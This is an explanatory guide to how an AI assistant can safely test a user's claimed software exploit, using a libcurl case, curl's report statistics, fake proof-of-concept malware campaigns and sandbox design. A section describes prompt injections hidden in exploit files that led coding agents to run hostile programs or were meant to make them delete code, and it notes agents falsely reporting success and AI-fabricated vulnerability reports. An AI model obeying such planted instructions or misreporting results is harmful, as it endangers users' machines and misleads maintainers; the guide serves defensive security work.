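# How an AI assistant can safely test a user's claimed exploit

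## The task and its three risks

People now bring security claims to AI assistants that can run code. Suppose a user writes that they have found an unknown flaw in libcurl, the open-source library that many programs use to fetch data over the web. The user says a malicious server can send a reply that makes libcurl write past the end of a block of memory, which crashes the program and might let the server's operator take it over. The user pastes sixty lines of Python as proof and asks the assistant to confirm the flaw before they report it.

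The user is claiming a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or an encryption scheme that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to do this. A proof of concept (PoC) is a small exploit or input meant only to show that a vulnerability is real, and the user believes the sixty lines are one. If libcurl's maintainers agree, they will fix the flaw and publish it as a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. If the program misbehaves but nobody gains anything by it, they will call it a bug and publish no CVE.

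What the assistant can do depends on its tools. Without a code tool, it can only read the script and give an opinion. If it has one, the model writes a command, and the software around it runs the command and returns the output as text, which the model uses to choose its next command. To test the libcurl claim, it would install the version the user named, run the script and look for the crash. The commands may run in a hosted sandbox, an isolated environment on the provider's servers that limits what code can read, change or contact. Many coding agents instead run commands on the user's computer, often with the user's permissions, so a script the agent starts can open any files and saved passwords the user can open.

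Running the script is a better test than judging the write-up, because a convincing write-up takes almost no effort to produce. Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl (the project that makes libcurl), analyzed one such report in a talk in October 2026. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), list its faults: the vulnerable function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugger session and processor values were made up. The report contained everything a careful report should, so a reader judging it by form would have accepted it, but anyone who tried to reproduce the crash would have failed. Stenberg told Computer Weekly, in *Vulnerability reports*, that bad reports used to be easy to spot, whereas the newer ones are long, detailed and plausible for some time before the inconsistencies show.

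Running an exploit can also miss a real flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* of 22 November 2026 noted that Java4Shell, a flaw in a widely used version of Java, is hard to exploit and depends on specific processors. A tester with the wrong processor could see no effect and wrongly conclude that the software is safe.

### Three ways the test can do harm

The script may harm the machine that runs it. Some exploits crash whatever they touch, which a tester would expect. A more dangerous script only pretends to be an exploit so that someone will run it, and then copies the tester's passwords. The user may not know this, since they may have found the code on a forum, or it may load a package that someone else has tampered with. In November 2026, an attacker with stolen credentials pushed password-stealing code into tens of thousands of repositories (project folders) on the code-hosting site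 GitHub, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* of 15 November 2026. In more than 1,800 of them, the code ran and sent secrets to the attacker. A week later, Help Net Security reported a credential stealer in two releases of an official Microsoft package for Python. Neither attack used a fake proof of concept, but both delivered hostile code through channels people had reason to trust. A sincere user's script can carry hostile code in the same way.

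The test may also reach a live system, one outside the sandbox that real people or organizations use. This can happen without malice. The script may contain the address of a real server, left over from its author's experiments, or the user may suggest trying the exploit on a public website because that is quicker than building a copy. If the exploit works, the assistant has broken into or crashed a stranger's server, and the owner cannot tell the test from a real attack.

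There can be many such servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described CVE-2026-98432, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system (the kernel) that an attacker can trigger over the network without logging in. Anthropic says its Claude model wrote a PoC that takes full control of servers listening for connections over multipath TCP, a networking feature. The researcher Marcus Hutchins scanned for the feature and counted about 2.1 million reachable servers. Debian, a common version of Linux, enables it by default, so many operators probably don't know it is on.

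The third risk is that the assistant's help turns a failed attack into a working one. Say the libcurl script stops with an error. The assistant corrects a wrong value and runs the script again, and it gets further before failing elsewhere. After a few rounds of what looks like ordinary debugging, the user has a working exploit.

Models can do much of this work. Hackaday reported that in October 2026 OpenAI ran an automated pipeline, built on an unreleased security-focused model, on the Linux kernel. It found 2,300 candidate bugs, reproduced 1,700 of them and produced 948 working exploits, each of which gives an ordinary account on a standard desktop Linux machine full control of that machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 per exploit. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for a single exploit of this kind.

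For about 750 bugs, the difference between 1,700 and 948, the pipeline confirmed that the bug was real but produced no exploit. Confirming a flaw and building an attack on it are separate tasks, and the user in the opening case asked only for confirmation.

Repairing a broken exploit most helps people who could not have repaired it alone. Well-equipped groups may not need a chat assistant for this. Google's threat researchers found at least one operation that turns a newly released patch into a working attack with no human involved, according to Help Net Security. That reduces the concern about such groups but has little effect on the concern about less capable users.

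These risks need different precautions. A good sandbox protects the machine it runs on and, if it blocks outgoing traffic, other people's systems. But it doesn't reduce the risk from an exploit that the assistant has repaired and handed back in the chat.

### What refusing costs

An assistant that declined to test anything would avoid all three risks, but it would also turn away real discoveries, which people now routinely make with AI help. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months and that every one involved AI to some extent. By his weekly letter of 9 October 2026, the project had a record 24 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, including one of high severity. Many people ask him to ignore AI-assisted reports on principle. He answers that ignoring a real vulnerability because of how someone found it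 leaves curl's users exposed.

If an assistant declines to check a finding, human reviewers will not reliably check it either. Help Net Security reported that the security firm ProjectDiscovery found that almost half of security teams at organizations with at least 5,000 employees shelve or close findings they have not fully checked, and that the teams blame lack of time. In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from another firm, Contrast Security, that shows how much time review can take. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, the review came to $128,000 before anyone had fixed anything.

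Refusal also leaves false beliefs uncorrected. A user whose claim goes untested may well report it anyway, and maintainers then have to spend time assessing it. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that the first assessment of a report takes anywhere from hours to several days and usually involves more than one member of the security team. The user can be harmed too. In a letter of 14 August 2026, Stenberg described a researcher who seemed to have been "grossly misled by his AI" and whom the project banned. A fair test beforehand might have saved the maintainers' time and prevented the ban.

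A false belief can even damage the software. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes one mistaken finding in a batch of AI findings that curl received in November 2026. The proposed patch would have removed correct code and introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

### How often such claims are true

curl also offers an unusually long public record of how claims like the user's turn out. From April 2019 the project paid for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs such reward programs, known as bug bounties. Five years in, Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 69 vulnerabilities in 439 submissions, or 15.7%. A year later bagder's tally stood at 78 in 520, exactly 15%, and another 104 reports described ordinary bugs. Only 11 of the 520 carried the label "AI slop", for junk that a model had written. That leaves more than 300 reports that were wrong for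 older reasons.

The rate fell in 2025, when the project received twice as many reports as in 2024 and fewer than 5% of them were valid, Stenberg told Computer Weekly. Early in 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability. Stenberg stopped the payments at the end of January, hoping to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched reports, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, but that worked less well, so it returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

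The reports that came in after that were much better. In April, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the confirmed share back at 15 to 16%, even though submissions were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. When someone asked what the project had done differently, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had just ended its bounty, which may have driven off some of the worst submitters. Still, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and Django, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and better tools explain that more easily than the end of curl's bounty does. The improvement was not universal. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes a GitHub security engineer still complaining in May of a flood of submissions that demonstrated no real security impact. GitHub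 began to require a working PoC with each submission that month.

The evidence for late 2026 is patchier. In October, curl received about ten reports a day for a stretch, according to Stenberg's letter of 24 October 2026. The overloaded maintainers decided to handle everything of low or medium severity in public on GitHub, a change he explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). That made reports harder to count, according to his letter of 5 December 2026, so there is no overall rate to compare with the April figure. The closest substitute comes from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects for vulnerabilities and that curl had asked to join. In November it delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, of which the maintainers confirmed five (11.1%).

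Stenberg added that this was below the 2026 average for vulnerability reports, so the average was above 11%. The team had also raised its standard for calling a problem even a low-severity vulnerability, which alone lowers the rate. In his letter of 21 November 2026, he counted eight new reports and no confirmed vulnerabilities, but a single week is even weaker evidence of the usual rate.

These findings may not carry over well to an assistant's users. curl is a single project and among the most heavily examined software in the world, so its easy flaws have probably already been found. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly that curl's experience "looks meaningfully different" from that of many other programs. His company sells those programs, but his reason is sensible: open-source teams are small and have fewer people to screen reports before they reach the maintainer.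 Everyone in curl's figures had also decided to file a report, whereas an assistant's users include people who would drop the idea after one failed run, students trying out exploits for flaws that have had a CVE for years, and people who want a working attack and don't plan to report anything. A student's old exploit is very likely to be genuine, while an untested hunch is probably less likely to be genuine than the average report to curl.

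The base rate justifies doubt, but it doesn't replace a test. When curl's share of valid reports was lowest, an assistant that called every claim false would have been right more than 95% of the time but would have missed every real flaw.

The kind of error has changed too, and for a tester this may matter more than the percentage. The maintainers judged 36 of the 45 findings in the November batch (80%) to be "just a bug", compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. The invented crash on Stenberg's slides is the older kind of false claim, which a tester can expose by running the code once. In the newer kind, the program does misbehave, often after a sequence of options that no real application would use, but the misbehavior isn't a vulnerability. The sixty lines of Python in the opening case may well crash something when the assistant runs them, but the assistant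 would still have to work out whether the crash gives a malicious server any power that the program's owner did not grant.

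## Reading the claim and the code before running anything

No single run can test the libcurl user's claim as written. The user does not say which program crashed or how it was using libcurl, and combines a claim about a bad memory write with a much larger claim about taking control.

Before running anything, the assistant can rewrite the claim as a statement with five parts.

| Part | In the libcurl case |
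|---|---|
| Software and version | The release the user named, built with default options on 64-bit Linux |
| Attacker's starting access | Control of a server that the victim's program connects to, and no access to the victim's machine |
| Input | The reply that the user's script sends |
| Forbidden effect | libcurl writes past the end of a block of memory |
| Observation that would show the claim false | libcurl reads the whole reply, and a memory checker reports no such write |

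A memory checker watches how a program uses memory and stops the program at the first improper write. The full claim is that someone who controls a server, and has no other access, can make this release of libcurl write past the end of a block of memory by sending this reply to a program that uses it. If libcurl reads the whole reply and the checker reports no such write, the claim is false.

The takeover has dropped out. Maintainers can fix a bad write without anyone demonstrating a takeover, and demonstrating one would mean building the attack.

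The attacker's starting access probably matters most for the newer kind of false claim, in which the program misbehaves but nobody gains anything. Suppose libcurl really does crash, but only when the program using it sets a nonsensical combination of options. The server's operator can't set those options, so the claim is false.

The assistant also has to define the forbidden effect exactly. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from the security firm Mandiant, warned that malformed input from an AI agent might crash an unrelated background process and lead the agent to report success. A test that looks for a bad write by libcurl, rather than for any crash, would avoid that mistake.

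Memory errors are easy to check because a tool can detect them. If a user claims that a web shop shows one customer another's invoices, whether that is forbidden depends on what the shop's owner meant to allow, and the code may not record that. The statement of the claim then needs a rule from the documentation or the owner. Without one, the assistant can report what the shop did, but not whether it was a vulnerability. Czarniak noted that when an attempt to exploit such a flaw has no clear outcome, an agent can't reliably tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the attempt was badly built. It helps to write down what observation would falsify the claim before the run, when there is no result to explain away.

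Users often leave parts out. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, collected 470,921 PoCs from 13 platforms and found that the accompanying reports typically lacked about 30% of what a reader needs to understand and reproduce the flaw. A first-time finder's notes are unlikely to be more complete than these published reports. The assistant can ask for a missing part, or fill it in and tell the user what it assumed. In the libcurl case, the most useful question is which program crashed and how the user started it.

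### Claims that reading can settle

Some claims fail at this stage because the supplied script never involves the software it names. In the libcurl case, the script acts as the malicious server, so it doesn't need to call libcurl itself, but a program that uses libcurl must connect to it. If the script instead connects to itself with Python's built-in web client, which doesn't use libcurl, a crash is no evidence about libcurl. A write-up may also name a function that doesn't exist, as the invented report on Stenberg's slides did. A text search of the source code will usually reveal this in seconds.

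Other claims fail because the attack requires the access it is supposed to give. For example, a script meant to give an ordinary Linux user administrator rights achieves nothing if it works only when an administrator starts it. But needing an administrator to prepare a fair test, such as by installing the vulnerable program, doesn't count against the claim.

A third group of claims describes behavior that the documentation already covers. For example, the curl command-line tool's `--insecure` option turns off the check of a server's identity. A user who reports that curl accepts an impostor's server with this option on is describing its intended behavior. A documented feature can still be dangerous in a way its developers missed, but the user then has to argue that the design is wrong.

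An attack that needs an administrator's powers to gain an administrator's powers is not a vulnerability, so the claim can be rejected. A script that never uses libcurl is not evidence of the claimed flaw, but the flaw may still exist. Rejecting the claim because of such a script would be a false refutation, which means concluding that a claim is wrong when only the test or the supplied code was faulty.

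Reading is a weaker way to confirm a flaw. Czarniak pointed out that models can lose track of a safety check in a long file. If an unsafe value enters on line 10 and the program cleans it up on line 500, a model may report a flaw that isn't there. An assistant following the user's description through libcurl's source code could wrongly agree that nothing checks the length of the reply. The user's claim may itself come from a similar model making the same mistake, in which case a second reading adds little.

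### Why attackers use exploits as bait

Even if the claim seems plausible so far, it comes with sixty lines of code, and exploit code deserves more suspicion than most code. Security testers often need a proof of concept (PoC) for a particular flaw. Vetted collections don't cover every flaw, so testers turn to GitHub, which doesn't vet the code. They are often in a hurry. *Don't eat the ChocoPoCs!* (2026), published by YesWeHack, a company that sells security testing, says every hour counts when a critical flaw becomes public. Testers also expect an exploit to look strange and set off antivirus warnings, so the usual signs of malware alarm them less.

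El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2022), in *How security professionals are being attacked*, made the first large attempt to count fake proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs). In April 2022 they downloaded 47,313 GitHub repositories with PoCs for CVEs from 2017 to 2021. They looked for internet addresses on public blacklists, Windows programs that antivirus products considered malicious, and hostile commands hidden in encoded text. They found at least one of these in 4,893 repositories, or 10.3%.

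That figure is still widely quoted, but it is probably too high. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish addresses the code contacted from those that only appeared in a comment or help menu. They also counted duplicate repositories. When El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya removed duplicates for a later study, *SecurePoC* (2025), fewer than one in five repositories from the 2022 collection remained.

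The later study covered 20,423 unique repositories and CVEs from 2016 to 2024. An experienced analyst checked a random sample of the repositories that the study's tool had flagged, and confirmed malicious material in 33 of the 312 that contained compiled programs or web addresses. The study applied that rate, about 10.5%, to all 4,839 repositories flagged for such contents, which gave about 508 malicious repositories, or 2.5% of the collection. The study calls this a lower bound because it leaves out numeric addresses and encoded text. The drop from 10.3% to 2.5% comes largely from stricter counting and doesn't show that GitHub became safer.

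If 2.5% of the PoCs on GitHub are malicious, an assistant that ran 40 of them would expect to run one malicious one. A script the user wrote is probably safer than that, and a script from a forum may be worse, so it is worth asking where the code came from. Popularity is little help. A 2022 study found that a repository's stars and copies didn't separate malicious PoCs from honest ones, and researchers at Datadog later caught attackers' accounts starring one another's repositories.

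Help Net Security's *Budding infosec pros and aspiring cyber crooks targeted with fake PoC exploits* (2025) mentions an earlier attempt, in 2023, to spread malware through a fake exploit for WinRAR, a file compression program. More recent campaigns also target beginners. Starting in September 2025 or earlier, attackers on GitHub disguised Webrat, a program that gives them remote access to the victim's computer, as exploits for serious, much-discussed flaws. They had previously disguised it as cheats for computer games. Kaspersky's research site Securelist described the new targets as students and inexperienced security workers. These people are also likely to ask an assistant for help. Kaspersky found 15 of these repositories, apparently written with the help of generative AI, according to TechRadar's *Dangerous WebRAT malware now being spread by GitHub repositories*.

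In June 2026, YesWeHack and the security firm Sekoia uncovered a campaign that targeted security professionals. They found at least seven fake PoC repositories, published since November 2025, that installed a remote-access program they named ChocoPoC. It stole saved passwords, browser cookies and files. SC Media's *New ChocoPoC trojan targets security researchers with fake exploit code* (2026) reports that one of the packages carrying it had about 2,400 downloads, although downloads are not a count of victims. RepoGhost followed in September. *Вредоносный код спрятали среди ИИ, крипты и эксплойтов* (Antipov, 2026) describes it as malware hidden among AI, cryptocurrency and exploit tools in 52 repositories.

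### Reading the supplied code

The assistant can compare what the code does with what testing the claim requires, because even a genuine exploit contains code that looks hostile. The libcurl script needs to open a port on the tester's machine, wait for a connection and send one reply. It doesn't need to read the user's files, contact another computer or install anything. If it does any of these, the assistant should find out why before going further.

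The assistant can start by looking for IP addresses in the code. El Yadmani and colleagues treat a fixed public address in a PoC as a strong warning, because the PoC's author can't know which system the tester will test. The address may be where the code sends stolen data, or it may belong to a real server that the author once attacked. In either case, the assistant shouldn't run the code as it stands. Some apparent addresses are harmless. Of the 160 that El Yadmani and colleagues checked by hand, 42 were software version numbers.

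The assistant then looks at what the code writes and deletes. A PoC may reasonably save a log in its own folder, but there is no obvious reason for it to change settings or leave behind a file that runs whenever the computer starts.

Encoded text is harder to judge, because genuine exploits often store raw bytes that way. The assistant can decode the text and read the result without executing it. In the libcurl script, the decoded string fits the claim if it is a malformed reply, but not if it is another script. El Yadmani and colleagues describe a PoC in which attackers had added a long encoded string to real exploit code for a known flaw. The string decoded to a script that downloaded software to mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computer.

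The assistant should check downloads with the same care. Many Python projects include a list of packages to install, each of which may require others, and installing a package can run code. So the assistant should read the list before installing anything on it. If the script fetches a file from a link, the assistant should treat that file as part of the supplied code too.

Compiled programs, or binaries, are the hardest files to check by reading because they contain machine instructions instead of source code. A sixty-line Python script that acts as a server doesn't need one, and the assistant can ask for the source. Antivirus scans don't establish whether a binary is malicious. In the 2025 sample, the scanning service VirusTotal flagged 172 binaries as malicious, but the analyst confirmed only 16. Many of the rest were ordinary hacking tools or compiled exploits, which scanners tend to flag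 whatever their purpose.

### Instructions hidden in the files

The files may also contain an attack on the assistant itself. A model receives the user's request and the contents of the files it opens as text, and it can't always distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material a model reads so that the model will follow them. Czarniak warned that attackers can put such instructions in code comments or in packages the code depends on, for example to make an agent ignore vulnerabilities or send out secrets stored on the machine.

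In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, reported that when it asked coding agents to review the security of an open-source library, they ran a hostile program bundled with it. Hidden instructions have also appeared outside research. The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added one that directed AI agents to delete the project's tests and code. The AI Now Institute noted that Anthropic's Claude Code caught it but other agents did not.

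The assistant should treat everything in the files as evidence about them, not as a request. If the accompanying notes include an instruction to run a setup script first, that shows only that their author wanted people to run it. The assistant can use the five-part statement to check independently whether the test needs the script. The libcurl test needs the server script and a program that connects to it, so the assistant has no reason to run a "security checker" or "environment fixer". The assistant should also tell the user about any instruction aimed at AI models, since the user may not have seen it.

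This rule lowers the risk but can't remove it, because the model that applies the rule is the same model the text may fool. Czarniak therefore recommends running agents in isolated environments with few privileges, where a hijacked agent can do little damage. But isolation doesn't protect the assistant's verdict, because a comment claiming that curl's maintainers have already confirmed the flaw could sway its report without any hostile code running.

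### What reading misses

ChocoPoC got past the kind of reading described above. The exploit itself was genuine, according to *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026), a notice from RSOC, a security center at UT Austin. The PoC required an unfamiliar package, which required a second package with the hostile code in a compiled file. VirusTotal reported no detections. YesWeHack also found that the hostile code activated only when run as part of the complete PoC, so a trial run of the package alone showed nothing.

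YesWeHack's team caught the attack by checking who had published the repository and packages, and when. The repository's owner had opened their GitHub account two weeks earlier, and the first package was about a month old. These dates led the team to take the compiled file apart. An assistant can check names and dates in the same way, but attackers can also take over established accounts with normal-looking histories.

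Hostile code can also be split across files so that no single file looks malicious. Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) describes malware made of four files, none of which triggers an alert alone. Automated scanners tend to check files one at a time, so they can miss it, and so could an assistant that judges each file separately.

Code can also change after someone has read it. IT-Administrator's *Über 17.600 GitHub-Repositories verbreiten Malware* reported that in October 2026, attackers altered nearly 14,000 GitHub repositories within 34 hours, mostly by pointing existing download links at different malware archives. The assistant should therefore save a copy of everything it reads and run that copy rather than fetching the files again.

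Nobody knows how much malicious code gets through a careful reading. El Yadmani and colleagues checked 100 repositories that their tool had not flagged and found no malicious behavior. This is encouraging, but with a sample of 100, up to about 3% of unflagged repositories could still be malicious, which is more than the 2.5% they estimated for the whole collection. They also expect their tool to miss code that attackers have encrypted.

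Suppose the libcurl script passes every check. It uses only Python's standard library, contacts nothing and sends one odd reply. The assistant still needs to isolate it, because if the claim is true, libcurl will overwrite memory it shouldn't, and reading the script doesn't reveal what the program will do next. On the user's own computer, the program would run with the user's permissions.

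## Isolating code that may be hostile

The assistant should run the libcurl script, and the program the script attacks, in a sandbox where neither can do much damage. Every sandbox shares something with its host, the machine it runs on, and a flaw in a shared part can let hostile code escape. The most important shared part is usually the kernel. Programs send the kernel requests, known as system calls, to open files, start other programs or use the network. Hostile code can send the same requests with values chosen to trigger a bug in the kernel.

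### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

The weakest option is to restrict the programming language, for example by running the user's script in a copy of Python with the file and network functions removed. Dower (2017) advised against this in *PEP 551*, a since-withdrawn guide to running Python in secure environments, noting that people had tried for years with no general success. Hostile code can often tamper with the restrictions because they are in the same process. Dower's alternatives were to run ordinary Python inside something at least as strong as a virtual machine, or to stop unapproved code from starting. Restricting Python would also do little for the libcurl test, because libcurl is written in C and Python's restrictions wouldn't apply to its code.

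A process sandbox restricts a program from outside. On Linux, the kernel can refuse certain system calls from the program, hide most folders and cut off the network. But the program still makes its remaining system calls directly to the host's kernel. gVisor's developers, who make a competing kind of sandbox, describe such a program as one system call away from compromising the host. They also note that the system call filter has to be tailored to the program. That is hard to do for a stranger's exploit, and a filter loose enough for any program leaves most of the kernel exposed.

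A container, such as one started with the tool Docker, combines these restrictions with a separate file system, a separate list of processes and caps on memory and processor use. From inside, it looks like a separate computer, but it uses the host's kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues at Amazon, 2020) reported that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, needs 224. A container that must run arbitrary software therefore can't block very many system calls. Amazon had used containers to separate a single customer's programs from each other, but it put different customers in different virtual machines.

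Sharing a kernel now looks riskier because OpenAI's pipeline produced so many working Linux exploits in October 2026. A container's restrictions may stop some of these exploits, but a tester can't rely on the restrictions to stop an exploit hidden in a hostile script.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is itself an ordinary program, written in a language (Go) that prevents most memory errors. When the sandboxed program asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never sees the request. The Sentry does need the host for some jobs, but it uses a short list of calls. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, counted 55 host calls behind the 211 that gVisor then offered to programs. An attacker who takes over the Sentry holds only a tightly restricted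 process and still has to break the host's kernel, which shares no code with the Sentry.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, which the processor's hardware isolates from the host. Code that takes over this guest kernel can still be confined to the virtual machine. The guest shares with the host the processor and the virtual machine monitor, which is the host program that supplies the guest's virtual disks and network cards. A larger monitor has more code and devices for an attacker to target. In 2020, the widely used QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 emulated devices, while Amazon's Firecracker had about 50,000 lines and only a handful of devices. Firecracker also runs inside a process sandbox that permits only 24 system calls, to limit the damage if code in the guest exploits a bug in the monitor.

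It is hard to say in general whether a small virtual machine isolates hostile code better than gVisor, because the answer depends on how each is built and configured. Most people would rank the virtual machine higher, and gVisor's own introduction calls virtual machines the gold standard. But gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualization hardware doesn't make a system safer by itself, since the code that imitates a device can be more complex than a simple system call.

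A virtual machine is also better for testing exploits because it can run the exact kernel version named in the claim. gVisor imitates Linux, so an exploit for a bug in the real Linux kernel will probably fail inside gVisor even if the bug exists, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the claim is false.

### What stronger isolation costs

Speed is rarely a good reason to choose a weaker sandbox for this job. Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker starts running a program in under 125 milliseconds and adds about 3 megabytes of memory per virtual machine, compared with about 131 for QEMU. Amazon needed overhead that low because it runs thousands of virtual machines on one server. An assistant testing one claim needs a single virtual machine for a few minutes, so even QEMU's overhead is small for that purpose.

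gVisor's overhead on real applications can be much smaller than older figures suggest. Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, large downloads took 2.8 times as long, and opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox took 216 times as long. Bogomolov (2023), in *Releasing Systrap*, has since announced a faster way of intercepting system calls, which is now the default. Real workloads also spend much of their time on work other than these operations. In a report that gVisor (2021) published, the payments company Ant put the overhead below 1% for 70% of its applications and below 3% for another 25%, after considerable tuning.

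The libcurl test would fall between these extremes. Compiling libcurl means opening many files, which is slow in gVisor, but gVisor's *Production guide* states that work that mainly uses the processor should have little or no overhead. Even if compiling took several times longer than usual, the user would wait minutes rather than hours.

Changes in timing are a more serious problem than delay. Some flaws appear only if two operations happen in a particular order, and a sandbox can make that order more or less likely. When Amazon moved existing programs to Firecracker, the different timing exposed minor bugs in its own software development kit and in a widely used web library. A sandbox could also hide such a bug. If the user's claim depends on timing, one run inside gVisor that doesn't reproduce the flaw is weak evidence against the claim.

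### Network access

A strong boundary offers little protection if the tester has configured it to let things through. Code that takes over a sandbox can use anything the sandbox can access, so the settings deserve as much attention as the choice of technology.

The most important setting is egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. It should be off unless the test needs it. With egress off, a credential stealer can't send out what it collects, a script can't download more malware, and an exploit can't reach a live system. The libcurl test doesn't need egress, because the fake server and the program that connects to it can both run inside the sandbox and communicate over its internal network.

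The sandbox should have no route to the public internet, the host, or other computers on the local network, which often run services that nobody has secured against attacks from inside that network. The *Security Model* points out that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if the container can reach a vulnerable service on the host.

To prepare the test, the assistant may need to download the right libcurl release and the tools to compile it. It can get these from their official sources first, turn the network off, and only then copy in the user's script, so that the script never has access to the connection.

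A sandbox that blocks other network traffic may still allow name lookups, which a computer uses to find a server's numeric address before connecting to it. Attackers have used these lookups to leak data from networks that were otherwise closed. Turning off network access therefore has to include blocking lookups, and a failed attempt to load a web page doesn't prove that no data can get out.

If a test needs an outside server, the operator can allow connections to that address only. This gives less protection when the site accepts uploads, as code-hosting sites do, because the exploit can send stolen files there. The host should enforce the restriction, because an exploit that takes over the guest can change any firewall settings inside it.

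### Credentials and files

The sandbox should contain only what the test needs. In the libcurl case, that is the script, the libcurl source and a small program that uses libcurl. The user's home folder, browser data, passwords and access keys should stay out of it. If the test needs a login, the assistant can create an account with a made-up password on the copy of the software it is attacking.

Convenient defaults can undo a sandbox's isolation. For example, gVisor's command for quick trials, `runsc do`, gives the sandboxed program read access to the host's entire file system. A script run that way couldn't change the user's files, but it could read their saved keys and, if outbound network access is on, send them away. For serious testing, the gVisor developers recommend running gVisor through Docker instead, with only chosen folders visible.

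Some systems need a key inside the sandbox to connect it to the assistant. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers who run their own environments to use a restricted key that can only connect environments. Agent-generated code can read this key. OpenAI advises keeping all other secrets outside the sandbox and using a proxy, a relay that the sandboxed code can't inspect, to add them to approved requests.

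That arrangement suits ordinary coding work better than a test of hostile code. The proxy hides the secret, but a hostile script can still send requests through the proxy, which will attach the secret to them. Running the test without a proxy is safer. If the assistant's own connection must stay open, the script can run in a second environment inside the first, with no network access and no key.

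### Time, memory and disk

Hostile or faulty code can exhaust a machine's resources without escaping its sandbox. It can loop forever, fill the disk, or start copies of itself until the host slows to a halt. gVisor relies on the host's resource limits to prevent this. With Firecracker, the operator sets each virtual machine's memory and processor count and can cap its disk and network traffic.

The assistant should know the sandbox's limits before the run, because hitting one can look like a test result. If the host kills the libcurl program for using too much memory, the failure may look very much like the crash the user described. If time runs out before the fake server replies, the assistant may see no crash and conclude that the claim is false. Records kept outside the sandbox can show that a limit stopped the program.

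Dower also advised logging each action before blocking it, since otherwise "You will regret not knowing why your process disappeared." In an exploit test, the assistant can also use the log to warn the user. If the libcurl script tried to read a password file and the sandbox blocked it, the user needs to know, whether or not libcurl has a flaw. The log should be sent outside the sandbox as the test runs, because hostile code may erase anything stored beside it.

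### A fresh environment for each run

Each run should start from a clean copy of the same environment. An earlier run may have left behind a changed setting, a half-crashed program or a hidden process waiting for the next command. Any of these can spoil the result, and a hidden process can also steal whatever the assistant adds later. Virtual machines make this easy because the tester can save a prepared machine once, copy it for every run and delete the copies afterwards.

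Commercial services tend to reuse environments to save time. Amazon's Lambda service, which runs small programs for customers, keeps a Firecracker machine for up to 12 hours and uses it for many runs of one function. This is reasonable for a customer's own code, but the second run of an exploit test is supposed to be independent of the first.

### Output from the sandbox

Hostile code may have written any of the output that the assistant gets back from a run, including a fake memory report, a false success message or a prompt injection. The assistant should treat the output as a record of what the code printed and check anything important by other means, such as a memory checker's log that the code can't alter.

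Hosted tools often let the user download the files that a program saves in a certain folder. A hostile script can save a program there under a harmless name, so the assistant should pass on only the files it expected, such as a plain-text log.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

Few users set up Firecracker themselves. Most will rely on the code tool that comes with their assistant, and these tools have quite different defaults.

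Anthropic's sandbox restricts network access the most. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, as of August 2026, Claude's commands run in a container on Anthropic's servers with no internet access. Claude can't install packages during a run, so a user who wants libcurl tested would have to upload the source code, and Claude could compile it only with tools already in the container.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Containers* reference page listed two network policies for the Code Interpreter tool: no access, or access to named domains only. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes for agents, as of October 2026, allowed outbound access by default. A developer can disable it or restrict it to between 1 and 100 exact host names. The developer can also save the choice in a template, and sessions based on that template can't loosen it. This default is wrong for testing exploits, because a developer who forgets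 to change it gives a hostile script outbound access.

The boundaries themselves are harder to compare. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, as of November 2026, defines its container as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine". Anthropic describes a secure, sandboxed container but doesn't say whether it has its own kernel. The word "container" doesn't settle the question. Young and colleagues observed in 2019 that people had begun using it for almost any isolated environment faster or more convenient than a traditional virtual machine, including environments built on virtual machines.

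Both companies' containers can be reused. OpenAI's automatic mode reuses an active Code Interpreter container from earlier in the conversation, and a container expires after 20 minutes without use. Anthropic's containers last up to 30 days, and a developer can reuse one by giving its identifier. For a clean start, a developer can explicitly create a new container at OpenAI or omit the identifier at Anthropic. Anthropic also keeps container data, including uploaded files, for up to 30 days. A user testing an unpublished flaw may want to know that before uploading the proof.

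Memory and time limits vary too. Code Interpreter gives 1 gigabyte by default and up to 64 on request. OpenAI's agent sandboxes come in three sizes, from 1 to 16 gigabytes. Anthropic stops any command that exceeds a maximum time, and one way of running Python has a limit of 90 seconds per step. If a step runs longer, the output includes a timeout message, which helps the assistant tell a timeout from a crash.

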